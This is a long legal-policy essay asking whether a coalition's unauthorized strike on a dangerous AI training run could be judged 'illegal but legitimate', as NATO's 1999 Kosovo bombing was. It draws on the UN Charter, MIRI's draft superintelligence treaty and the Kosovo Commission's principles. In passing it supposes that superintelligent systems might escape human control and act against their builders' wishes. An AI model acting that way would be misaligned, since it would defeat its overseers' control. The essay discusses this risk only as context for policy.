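# "Illegal but legitimate" force: Kosovo 1999 as a model for stopping a dangerous AI project

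## The law on force and the proposal to use it against AI projects

In spring 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks. Its stated aim was to stop Yugoslav forces from killing and expelling the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo, a province of Serbia. The United Nations Security Council had not authorized the war, and no NATO member was defending its own territory. An independent commission concluded in 2000 that the war was "illegal but legitimate", meaning NATO had broken the law but had good moral and political grounds for doing so.

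Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that states should be ready to use force against projects to build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe far beyond the state where they run. A coalition that did this might well lack the Security Council's permission, as NATO did in Kosovo. Could its use of force also be called "illegal but legitimate"? No published work appears to apply that verdict to AI, so the comparison here has to be reconstructed from the law on force, the Kosovo debate and the proposals for enforcing limits on AI.

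### The ban on force

The law starts from Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that binds almost every state. It bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence, and from any other force that conflicts with the purposes of the UN.

The ban covers more than war. The Charter's predecessor, the Covenant of the League of Nations, had restricted only "resort to war", and governments could argue that a smaller operation did not count. The Charter's drafters therefore wrote "force". They meant armed force, according to the International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), written by a committee of lawyers from about twenty countries. The drafters rejected proposals to include economic pressure, so a state that refuses to sell AI chips to another does not breach Article 2(4). How far the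 ban reaches cyber operations is less certain.

The committee calls it unsustainable to read the ban as covering only force "against" a state's territory or independence. A coalition planning to bomb a data centre might rely on that reading, saying that it wants none of the host's territory and has no quarrel with its government. The drafters added the words about territory and independence to reassure weaker states, and they told the founding conference in San Francisco that they wanted no loopholes. If the host government consents to the operation, there is no breach.

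### Permission from the Security Council

The Charter has two exceptions to the ban, and the Security Council controls one of them. Under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications (Article 41). If it considers that these have failed or would fail, it may take military action (Article 42). The founders expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal, but no standing force was ever created. Instead, the Council authorizes willing states to use force, usually with the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures".

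The committee insists that authorization cannot be implied. In 2003 the United States and its allies claimed that a new resolution on Iraq had revived the authorization the Council gave more than a decade earlier for the war over Kuwait, but a clear majority of scholars found the argument unpersuasive. The Council does not approve an unlawful war merely by helping to restore order afterward, though some claimed it had done so after Kosovo. An alliance cannot authorize force in the Council's place, because Article 53 forbids regional bodies to take enforcement action without the Council's permission.

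The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The veto comes from Article 27 of the Charter, which requires nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", for any decision that isn't procedural. A vote against by any of the five therefore defeats a resolution, even if the other fourteen members support it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is voting on peaceful settlement. When the Council votes on force under Chapter VII, a permanent member may veto action against itself or a state it wants to protect.

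### Self-defence

The other exception, self-defence, does not require a Council vote. Article 51 preserves the right of states to defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs". The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the defender must report it to the Council at once. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. The threshold for an armed attack is not especially high. The International Law Association committee would count most uses of force likely to cause casualties or significant damage to property.

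Whether a state may strike before it is attacked is one of the most contested points in the law on force. The classic formula, from an American letter of 1842 about a British raid on United States territory, limits self-defence to a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The committee saw growing support for a right to act against a manifestly imminent attack, but no clear majority for or against it. After the attacks of September 2001, the administration of George W. Bush asserted a wider right to act against more distant threats from "rogue states", terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Few states agreed, and the United States later returned to requiring an imminent attack.

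An AI project fits badly into these rules. Even lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence require an imminent *armed* attack. Training an AI system is a computation, and the danger lies in what the finished system might do, possibly against its builders' wishes, at a time nobody can predict. A state would have a better claim to self-defence if a rival were about to use a finished system to attack its missile forces.

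Some lawyers and governments assert a third exception, for force that averts an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. The Charter does not mention it, and the committee describes it as controversial.

### Why anyone proposes force

The proposals respond to concern about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control over ASI as the default outcome if developers build it soon, with human extinction as the likely result. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long been at the pessimistic end of the field. Other experts give lower but not negligible odds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites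 a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which about 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These figures are judgements that nobody has a way to check.

If the danger is real, it remains even if most states hold back. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence could not survive a single failure, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring the bomb.

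Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in *TIME* magazine in March 2023 for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were assembling the chips for such a run, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Later proposals for military enforcement derive from his, which already included strikes on states that had never signed the agreement.

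Governments could also use force out of rivalry. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider what would happen if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, above all by making a rival's nuclear deterrent useless. A nuclear-armed rival could then see the project as a threat to its existence and attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyber operations or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Barnett and Scher call a world of such mutual threats "Threat of Sabotage" and rate its risk of war as high. They also doubt that it would be stable, because it lasts only while states can monitor and sabotage one another's projects.

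Motive matters for any comparison with Kosovo. NATO claimed to act for people other than its own citizens. A coalition enforcing a common limit on AI could make a similar claim on behalf of everyone at risk, but a state defending its military position could not, even if it bombed the same building.

### A treaty with force written into it

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a full draft of a treaty to be run by a coalition led by the United States and China. Each party would ban superintelligence projects at home. Under Article I, each party also "assists, or does not impede" reasonable steps that other members take to discourage or stop superintelligence projects in states outside the treaty. Those states would also lose access to AI chips that could be used for a dangerous project if left unsupervised.

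If one party suspects another of noncompliance, Article XI gives the suspected party 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. An Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, can then order extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Article XII defines these actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any single party may take them without a prior vote, against a member or a non-member, on "credible evidence" of work aimed at superintelligence. But force should come last, after steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, though a party may skip these steps in an emergency. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and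 the conditions on which it will stop. The article rules out regime change and annexation. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action once it has begun. Under Article XV, a state that withdraws remains exposed to the same measures.

The threshold is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and it presumes that unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that amount to train its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025. They set the limit low because better algorithms achieve more with each operation and nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do. A party could therefore claim to be acting in self-defence when it attacked a run smaller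 than ones that companies have already completed without disaster.

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the Charter for its legal basis and adds that self-defence against superintelligence "may require pre-emptive actions". The Bush administration found very little support for a similar reading. Putting the claim in a treaty does not solve the problem. Members could perhaps consent in advance to force on their own soil, though even that is arguable. They cannot consent for a state that never joined, and Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. The non-retaliation clause would stop members from objecting, but a strike on a non-member would be as unlawful as before. The precedents that Scher and colleagues list include the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025,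 but not Kosovo. These precedents show that states are willing to do such things, but they do not establish that the law permits them.

### The case against needing force

Katzke and Futerman think that armed enforcement may be unnecessary. Once political leaders share an understanding of the danger, they write, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes that the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, if the example is read as their definition of the game requires. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same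 is above one in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still suffice, and huge data centres are hard to hide.

The argument still relies partly on fear of war, and it assumes that governments are rational and well informed about the danger. Scher and colleagues keep military action available in case a government does not fit that assumption and sees a recklessly built superintelligence as a benefit. Which side is right depends on whether such a government will exist and have the chips it would need, and neither paper can settle that.

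As of October 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on how capable an AI system anyone may build. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their treaty did not exist. The United States and China have since agreed to a dialogue about AI, but it commits neither to stop anything. A coalition acting today would have no rule of its own to enforce.

### An invented test case

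The following case is hypothetical, and the treaty it describes does not exist today. Sixty states have signed a treaty banning training runs that could lead to superintelligence. A state without nuclear weapons has declined to join. It has a 300-megawatt data centre on its territory, where several intelligence services report that a run of the kind the treaty bans is under way. The host state denies that the run is dangerous.

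A site of that size could hold roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. A training run using all of them would pass the 10^24 threshold in the MIRI draft within a few hours. A really dangerous run would presumably take weeks or months, and other states could act during that time.

The sixty treaty states go to the Security Council. One permanent member, which has its own reasons for protecting the host, vetoes every resolution, including those that propose only sanctions. Twenty-five of the treaty states then form a coalition and consider bombing the site.

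Bombing the data centre would almost certainly be illegal under the rules set out above, because the host state has not consented, the Security Council has not authorized it, and no armed attack has occurred or is imminent. NATO's governments had no Council authorization in 1999 either, and the commission that judged their intervention in Kosovo found it illegal but legitimate. Could the same be true of bombing the data centre?

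## What "illegal but legitimate" means

The phrase comes from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo. Swedish Prime Minister Göran Persson set up the Commission in August 1999, two months after the bombing ended. Richard Goldstone, a South African judge and former chief prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, chaired it with Carl Tham, a former Swedish education minister. The eleven other members included the American international lawyer Richard Falk, the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff, the Palestinian politician Hanan Ashrawi and the Russian diplomat Oleg Grinevsky.

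The Commission was not a court. It could not order anyone to act, and neither NATO nor Yugoslavia had agreed to accept its findings. The authority of *The Kosovo Report*, which it published in 2000, depends only on how much readers trust the judgement of its thirteen well-informed members.

The Commission found the war illegal because NATO had not obtained the Security Council's prior approval. In its executive summary, it gave two main reasons for calling the war legitimate: NATO's governments had exhausted diplomacy, and the bombing had freed Kosovo's Albanian majority from long oppression under Serbian rule. In chapter 6, on international law, the Commission instead argued that a right of humanitarian intervention (force used in another state, without its consent, to protect people from mass abuse) does not fit the text of the UN Charter but may fit its spirit, because the Charter also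 aims to protect people. It placed the war in a grey zone between law and moral consensus.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the verdict, because a government deciding whether to attack can cite only what it knows at the time. The Commission pointed to the liberation of the Albanians, a result NATO could not be sure of in March 1999. The problem is worse with a dangerous AI project. If a coalition destroys a data centre and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the attack prevented one, so the coalition could not point to a result even afterwards.

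The Commission also did not want the war to serve as a model. RFE/RL quoted its conclusion that Kosovo taught "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" rather than opening a new era of humanitarian intervention.

### Why the bombing was illegal

Most international lawyers accept that NATO's intervention in Kosovo was illegal. In *The Kosovo Crisis*, Franchini and Tzanakopoulos examined the legal defences and rejected them all. They had to gather the defences from statements by governments and scholars, because NATO never set out a full legal argument and its members gave different reasons.

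Some defenders argue from the wording of Article 2(4) that force used to stop atrocities takes no territory and serves the UN's own purposes, so the ban does not cover it. Belgium made this argument to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, when Yugoslavia sued it in 1999. The Court had rejected a similar argument in its first case, fifty years earlier. The British navy had swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent, and Britain said that the sweep threatened neither Albania's territory nor its independence. The judges regarded this supposed right of intervention as a "policy of force" that had led to serious abuses in the past. In 1986, ruling on Nicaragua's case against the United States, the Court said that force was not an appropriate way to make a state respect human rights. Bombing a data centre does far more damage than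 sweeping mines, so a coalition that bombed one to stop an AI project and relied on the wording of Article 2(4) would have a weaker case than Britain had.

Belgium and France put most weight on three resolutions that the Security Council adopted on Kosovo in 1998. All three fell under Chapter VII, and in September the Council demanded steps to avert an "impending humanitarian catastrophe". But it never used the words "all necessary means". It said that it would consider "additional measures" if Yugoslavia did not comply, which left the next decision to the Council. Russia and China explained that they had not opposed the September and October resolutions only because they read neither as authorizing force. No other member of the Council contradicted them. If coalitions may treat such demands as permission to use force, permanent members also have a reason to veto the demands.

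Other lawyers claimed that the Council had approved the war after it began. Two days after the bombing started, Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution condemning it, and the Council rejected the draft by 12 votes to 3. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos answer that the Council decides nothing by rejecting a draft. Several states had complained that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's own violations. The Council can praise an intervention openly, as it did in 1992 when it commended a group of West African states for their efforts to restore peace in Liberia.

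On the day the bombing stopped, the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which set up a UN administration in Kosovo and authorized an international force to keep the peace. Alain Pellet, a French international lawyer, argued that the Council had endorsed the war's consequences and would hardly have done so if the war were a crime. Bruno Simma, a German lawyer who later became a judge at the ICJ, answered more convincingly that the Council often has to build on situations that somebody created illegally. Likewise, if a coalition bombed a data centre and the Council then sent inspectors to guard what was left, the bombing would still be unlawful.

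None of the main governments claimed self-defence, although there were proposals in NATO's parliamentary assembly to widen that right to cover "common interests and values". Vaughan Lowe, an Oxford lawyer, advised the British parliament that pushing the law in that direction would be unwise. The MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, does rely on self-defence.

The remaining possible basis is customary law, which states can create without a treaty through consistent practice joined to *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires what they are doing. A customary right of humanitarian intervention would be harder to establish than an ordinary customary rule, because lawyers widely regard the core of the ban on force as a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), which only another norm of the same rank can change.

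State practice before 1999 offered little support for a right of humanitarian intervention. India sent its army into East Pakistan in 1971, and in 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia and Tanzania moved against Uganda. All three governments claimed self-defence, though writers often cite these cases as humanitarian interventions. Only Britain had claimed a humanitarian right, when it acted to protect Iraq's Kurds in 1991. Over Kosovo, Belgium and Britain were the only NATO members that clearly claimed one. Germany and France insisted that the war set no precedent, which makes it hard to count their participation as support for a new rule permitting such wars.

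Reactions elsewhere were mostly hostile. Russia, China, India and the Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, opposed the bombing. In September 1999 the 132 developing states of the Group of 77 rejected the idea of a right of humanitarian intervention.

The argument returned in April 2017, when the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after a chemical attack. Jennifer Trahan, in *In Defense of Humanitarian Intervention* (2017), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, wanted to keep a small legal exception of the kind that Britain and Denmark defend. Kevin Jon Heller replied on the same blog with *Why Unilateral Humanitarian Intervention Is Illegal and Potentially Criminal* (2017). He found that only one state explicitly and regularly endorsed a right to intervene, while the 120 states in the Non-Aligned Movement and the 134 in the Group of 77 rejected it. Customary law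 depends on what states accept, so Heller has much the stronger case.

### What a state owes after breaking the law

A breach has legal consequences even if nobody enforces them. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, set these out in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). A state that violates an obligation must stop and make full reparation for the injury. It may have to restore what it took, pay compensation or give "satisfaction", which can mean a formal apology. The Articles do not provide for fines or other punishment of the state itself.

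The International Criminal Court can try individual leaders for the crime of aggression, which means using force in a way that by its character, gravity and scale is a "manifest" violation of the Charter. It has been able to hear such cases only since 2018. Unless the Security Council refers a case, the Court cannot try aggression committed by nationals of states outside its statute, such as the United States, China and Russia, or on those states' territory.

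NATO's members faced none of this over the war itself. Yugoslavia sued ten of them at the ICJ in April 1999, and the Court eventually dismissed every case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the bombing was legal. In its first orders, the Court noted that states remain responsible for unlawful acts whether or not they accept its jurisdiction. The United States did apologize for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and paid China $28 million for the damage, but the payment was for a targeting mistake, and the United States never conceded that the war was unlawful.

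### Four meanings of "legitimate"

Lawyers who use the Commission's phrase disagree about what "legitimate" means. Four readings recur in the Kosovo debate, and they differ on what a state owes after it has used force.

On the simplest reading, the phrase means that NATO did the morally right thing although the law forbade it. Antonio Cassese, an Italian lawyer who had been the first president of the Yugoslavia tribunal, wrote in 1999 that force was ethically justified, yet "this moral action is contrary to current international law". The Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons took nearly the same view, finding the war legally doubtful but morally justified. Legitimacy in this sense does not depend on anyone's approval, so a war could be legitimate even if most governments objected.

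A state that acted from moral duty has nothing to apologize for, but it would still owe reparation, since the Articles make no exception for good motives. Perhaps it should also accept a penalty. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham detested the idea of legitimate lawbreaking, as The Independent recalled in *Donald Trump's air attack on Syria may have been unlawful*. He held that people who break the law must accept the punishment, however good their motives. Civil disobedience rests on a similar idea, because protesters who go to jail willingly show that they still respect the law. No NATO government offered to accept a comparable penalty over Kosovo.

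Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, preferred to think of the war as a crime with mitigating circumstances. In *Recourse to Force* (2002) he used the case of Dudley and Stephens, two English sailors adrift in a lifeboat in 1884 who killed the cabin boy and ate him to stay alive. The court held that necessity was no defence to murder and sentenced them to death. The Crown then cut the sentence to six months in prison, which spared the men but left the rule against murder in place. Franck argued that certain illegal uses of force should likewise have reduced or nominal consequences.

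A state that sought mitigation would have to accept that it broke the law and submit to some kind of judgement. It is less clear how mitigation would work between states, because there is no prison sentence to shorten and the Articles tie reparation to the damage done rather than to guilt. But other states can soften their response, whether that is condemnation, sanctions or a lawsuit.

Something like this happened in 1960, after Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, in Argentina. The Security Council treated the kidnapping as a violation of Argentina's sovereignty and asked Israel for "appropriate reparation", but it also noted the worldwide concern that Eichmann should face justice. Israel expressed regret, and the two governments declared the matter closed, but Israel kept Eichmann and put him on trial. Kidnapping one man is a much smaller breach than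 eleven weeks of bombing.

Jure Vidmar, a law professor at Maastricht, offers a legal theory for this kind of leniency in *Excusing illegal use of force*. A justification, such as self-defence, makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves the act unlawful but spares whoever committed it. Vidmar thinks "illegal but legitimate" works like an excuse, so the use of force stays illegal and cannot count as evidence that the law has changed. He admits that the distinction is hard to maintain in a system with no central authority, and that it would cause trouble if states accepted one another's excuses too readily.

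Simma wanted Kosovo to remain an exception. He thought that "only a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality, because the alliance had kept as close to the Security Council's resolutions as it could. Moral and political considerations might compel states to act, and he could accept illegality as an openly declared last resort, but not as a general policy. On this reading, a breach is legitimate when other states tolerate it on the understanding that it will not happen again. The state that acted faces no penalty and need not apologize, but it must sincerely commit to not repeating the act.

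Governments sometimes try to get this result by keeping quiet about the law. According to an analysis on Just Security, American and NATO officials listed factors that explained the bombing instead of giving a legal justification for it, on the theory that this might limit the precedent. Lowe doubted that it would work, because any other state can call its own war exceptional.

Cassese at first went further than any of this. The Latin title of his 1999 article means that law arises from wrongdoing, which reverses an old maxim that it cannot. He suggested that Kosovo might gradually lead to a new rule of customary law allowing armed countermeasures solely to end large-scale atrocities that amount to crimes against humanity and threaten the peace. The first state to act would break the law, but if enough others accepted its claim, later states could act lawfully. A state that hopes for this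 should declare its legal claim openly and invite others to rely on it. Apologizing or promising not to repeat the act would weaken the claim.

A few months later Cassese reconsidered and concluded that "it is premature to maintain that a customary rule has emerged". Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, writing after the 2017 strike on Syria, thought this was still true.

### Objections to the category

Franchini and Tzanakopoulos dislike the word "legitimacy", calling it a "weasel word" that everyone can support because it hides what people disagree about. They ask whose definition applies, whose values it reflects, who decides whether a particular war qualifies, and what happens if it does. They cite Roberts's *Legality vs. legitimacy* (2008) for these questions. Roberts also warned that any list of criteria for a legitimate war will be vague, and will cover some wars it shouldn't and miss some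 it should.

Opinion on the Kosovo bombing was divided. Václav Havel, the Czech president, praised it as a war fought for principles, while the British journalist Robert Fisk called it a criminal act. A similar dispute broke out when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, condemned the attack and cited the UN Charter. A column reposted by QOSHE, *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* (2026), noted that the higher bar some people had in mind was morality.

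*When may states use force?*, in The Strategist, replies that if every party to a decision made a good-faith effort to address the same criteria with evidence, it would be reasonable to expect agreement in the cases that deserve it. That may be so, but the critics' point is that states often do not act in good faith.

They are easier to answer if legitimacy means acceptance by other states, because acceptance leaves a record. The University of Surrey's *Air Strikes on Syria* compares the 12 to 3 vote over Kosovo with the response to the American, British and French strikes on Syria in April 2018. Russia's draft condemning those strikes also failed, but with only eight votes against it, three in favour and four abstentions. By that measure, the Kosovo war was more widely accepted. But five of the fifteen Security Council members in 1999 belonged to NATO, and most UN members belonged to the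 Non-Aligned Movement, which had called for an end to the fighting and a return to diplomacy under the UN. Knowing which states accepted the war doesn't settle whose acceptance should count.

Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, worried instead about colleagues who concluded that the bombing was illegal, found that answer inadequate and went on to ask whether it was moral. In "The Lady Doth Protest Too Much" (2002), he feared that this turn to ethics would make international law an uncritical instrument of the foreign policy of the powerful, since they are the ones able to act on their moral judgement. In *Legality Versus Legitimacy* (2002), Chesterman saw a similar pattern in arguments about Kosovo, which treated law as one policy justification among others. After the 2018 strikes, a Lawfare writer thought the process had gone further, and that moral legitimacy now appeared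 to be creating lawfulness rather than standing in for it. An article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, concluded that the Charter's limits on force become meaningless if "illegal but legitimate" becomes an accepted principle.

Vidmar's distinction gives the ban some protection, because if everyone agrees that an excused war was illegal, the rule still applies to the next case. Trahan's solution could weaken the ban more, because it would write an exception into the law that any state could invoke. However, governments rarely admit a breach. In March 1999 the British ambassador told the Security Council that NATO's action was legal, and though some NATO members seemed uneasy about the law, none admitted breaking it. Outsiders reached the verdict "illegal but legitimate" later, and it protects the ban much less well if the states that use force never accept that they acted illegally.

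The remaining objection is that the category has no legal effect. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos call "legitimate" a legally irrelevant qualification. In *The Clearly Illegal US Missile Strike in Syria*, which DIPublico reposted, Marko Milanovic made a related point about the 2017 strike. He argued that a government may decide to break the law because it thinks higher moral considerations justify the breach and the political consequences will be minor, but this gives it no legal argument. He added that the moral case assumed the strike would do more good than harm, which nobody could test at the time. Nancy Simons, in *The Legality Surrounding the US Strikes in Syria* (2017), on Opinio Juris, warned that the strike might have legal consequences even though it had drawn support instead of sanctions.

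They are right about a court like the ICJ, which would have to find an illegal war illegal. Legitimacy can still affect whether other states impose sanctions, sue or retaliate, and for most governments that probably matters more than a court's ruling. Legitimacy might also count in a criminal trial. Trahan claimed that a narrowly defined humanitarian intervention clearly would not be the crime of aggression, but Heller thought she was far too confident. Much depends on whether judges would consider the moral case for a war when deciding whether a violation was "manifest". The International Criminal Court has never tried anyone for aggression, so the question is open.

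The Commission thought the gap between legality and legitimacy was unhealthy and proposed that states close it in stages. They would agree on principles for humanitarian intervention, have the UN General Assembly adopt them, and eventually amend the Charter. Popovski and Turner's *Legality and Legitimacy in International Order* quotes a UN panel that wanted a common understanding of when force is "both legal and legitimate". Governments have not made that amendment, and the Commission's stopgap, "illegal but legitimate", is still in use.

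### Which reading would an AI coalition need?

Nobody appears to have applied these readings to an AI case, so the comparison has to be a reconstruction. Suppose the twenty-five states in the invented example bomb the data centre over the host state's objections.

States that bomb a training run and claim to have done their moral duty have to be right that the run was likely to cause a catastrophe and that bombing it made the world safer. Outside observers had documented killings in Kosovo by March 1999, but the danger from an unfinished AI system is a forecast, and experts disagree widely about the odds.

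The coalition could not honestly call the strike a one-off. Its members have signed a treaty with a standing limit on training runs, and the limit deters other governments only if they expect the coalition to strike again. Simma refused to accept a general policy of this kind, and Article XII of the MIRI draft would write one into a treaty.

To establish a new rule, the coalition would need most states to accept a right to bomb dangerous AI projects, and many states have rejected even the narrower right to use force to stop mass killing. The rule would also apply to coalition members, so a rival government could cite it to justify bombing an American or British laboratory. Cassese's proposal would not help the coalition much, because it covered only crimes against humanity, and training an AI model is not one.

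Mitigation requires the least of the coalition. The coalition would have to admit the breach, publish its evidence, stop once the site was out of action and pay for the damage. It would not have to show that the law allowed the strike or promise never to act again. Nor would it have to prove that the danger was real, because a judge can be lenient with people who acted on an honest and well-founded belief that turned out to be wrong. At $25,000 a chip, 200,000 H100s would cost $5 billion, or $200 million for each of the twenty-five states. Paying for the buildings and compensating anyone killed or injured would add to that. The coalition could also accept the ICJ's jurisdiction before it acted, so that the host state's claim would not fail as Yugoslavia's did.

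The MIRI draft would need rewriting to fit this reading, since a state that claims self-defence is claiming that it broke no law. Wealthy governments might also come to see compensation as the price of a strike, and $200 million is not much to a large state. Dudley and Stephens stood trial and went to prison before they were freed. A coalition that denied the breach and refused to appear before any tribunal could not expect the same leniency, because no court would have convicted it.

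## The Commission's eleven tests, applied to Kosovo

*The Kosovo Report* (2000), by the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, gives a verdict on NATO's 1999 intervention and sets out eleven principles for judging humanitarian interventions in general. The Commission meant the principles for governments deciding whether to use force and for anyone judging a war afterwards, and they apply with or without a UN mandate.

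Three of the principles are thresholds. An intervention that fails any of them is not legitimate.

1. Either people are suffering severe and sustained violations of human rights or the laws of war, or their state has collapsed and left them exposed to great suffering and risk.
2. In every phase of the operation, the overriding aim is to protect the victims directly.
3. The intervening states use a method that they can reasonably expect to end the catastrophe as fast as possible. They take specific steps to protect all civilians, avoid damage to civilian society and do not punish the target government.

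The other eight, which the Commission calls contextual, raise or lower the degree of legitimacy.

4. The intervening states have made a serious attempt at a peaceful solution, one that would reliably end the abuse.
5. The lack of Security Council authorization does not settle the matter if a permanent member has vetoed action, or if states reasonably expect a veto and cannot practically turn to the General Assembly.
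6. They have tried lesser measures such as sanctions, embargoes and unarmed observers without success, and further delay would make a catastrophe significantly more likely.
7. No state acts alone. Several take part, and they decide through some multilateral process.
8. No principal organ of the UN, above all the Security Council or the ICJ, has formally condemned the intervention.
9. The intervening forces follow the laws of war even more strictly than in an ordinary war.
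10. The intervening states seek no territory or economic gain, and they are willing to withdraw their troops and lift economic pressure as early as the humanitarian aim allows.
11. After the fighting, they commit enough resources to sustain the population and rebuild the society, so that everyone in it can return to normal life.

The Commission did not weight the contextual principles or say how many of them a war could fail. Some use the word "must", as the thresholds do, so a reader could easily treat them as conditions too.

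The Commission started from a shorter list by the Danish Institute of International Affairs, which suggested five possible criteria: serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, a failure by the Security Council to act, a multilateral basis, necessary and proportionate force, and "disinterestedness" by the intervening states. The Danish Institute was reluctant to create any basis for force outside existing law. The Commission added a duty to rebuild afterwards and a requirement that the UN not censure the intervention, and it asked for stricter conduct than the laws of war require. But it weakened the disinterestedness criterion, because its tenth principle excludes only territorial and economic goals. A coalition may therefore also act to protect its own reputation or security.

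### A scorecard

The Commission listed its principles but did not grade NATO's war on each one. It wrote that the framework should structure debate about Kosovo and that "reasonable disagreement is to be expected". The grades below are therefore inferred, mostly from the Commission's own findings. Dates and votes come from Franchini and Tzanakopoulos.

| Principle | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
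| 1. Severe abuse or state collapse | Met | Around 1,000 civilians dead by September 1998; more than 400,000 people driven from home by March 1999 |
| 2. Aim of protecting victims | Met | NATO's demands all concerned the safety and future of Kosovo's people |
| 3. Method | Not met | NATO relied on a short air campaign and did not prepare for mass expulsions |
| 4. Peaceful solution | Partly met | Negotiations in October 1998 and February 1999, but confused diplomacy and early threats of force |
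| 5. Recourse to the UN | Partly met | Russia was committed to a veto, but NATO also avoided the General Assembly |
| 6. Lesser measures | Met | An arms embargo, a negotiated withdrawal and unarmed monitors, followed by renewed fighting |
| 7. Collective action | Met | Every NATO member had to agree |
| 8. No UN censure | Met | The Security Council rejected a condemnation by 12 votes to 3; the ICJ ordered nothing |
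| 9. Stricter conduct in war | Not met | Cluster bombs, attacks on civilian infrastructure and about 500 civilian deaths |
| 10. No gain, early exit | Partly met | No territorial or economic demands, but an embargo on Yugoslavia outlasted the war |
| 11. Rebuilding | Partly met | Over 800,000 refugees home by November 1999, but more than half of the Serb population gone |

Kosovo meets the first threshold on evidence from before the bombing alone. In January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak, where international monitors found signs of executions and mutilation of unarmed civilians. The Commission also discussed the argument that states may bypass the Security Council to stop crimes as extreme as genocide, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether Kosovo had reached that stricter threshold.

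NATO also meets the Commission's second principle, which concerns the aim of an intervention. *Kosovo*, an international lawyer's article first presented in July 1999, lists the five objectives that NATO called non-negotiable. Yugoslav forces had to stop killing and leave Kosovo, a NATO-led force had to enter, all refugees had to return, and there had to be a political settlement. NATO's motives were more mixed. The Commission observed that the major powers would not accept an outcome that damaged the alliance's credibility, and that they may have wanted a renewed NATO at the centre of European security after the Cold War. The intervention would therefore have more trouble meeting the Danish criterion of disinterestedness than the Commission's second principle.

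The Commission is inconsistent about diplomacy. In its executive summary, it says that NATO's governments had exhausted every diplomatic avenue, but in chapter 6 it says that they did not make a maximal effort at the UN and were either using threats as diplomacy or treating war as a foregone conclusion. There is some evidence for both views. Yugoslavia refused to sign the agreement offered at Rambouillet, France, in February 1999, and the Commission thought the two sides' minimum goals were irreconcilable. But it also found that the diplomacy of 1998 was full of confusion and mixed signals, and that the best chance of a settlement came before 1998, when no major government was willing to press for one.

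NATO has only a partial excuse for going around the UN. The Commission accepts that states need not wait for a Security Council veto they reasonably expect, but only if it is impractical to appeal to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. NATO's governments did not appeal to the Assembly because they were unlikely to win the two-thirds majority they needed, not because they were unable to hold a vote.

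The absence of UN censure is weak evidence in NATO's favour, because the United States, Britain and France were all fighting the war and any of them could have vetoed a condemnation. The ICJ refused to order a halt to the bombing only because it appeared to lack jurisdiction, so its refusal has no bearing on whether the war was justified.

### Did the bombing make the expulsions worse?

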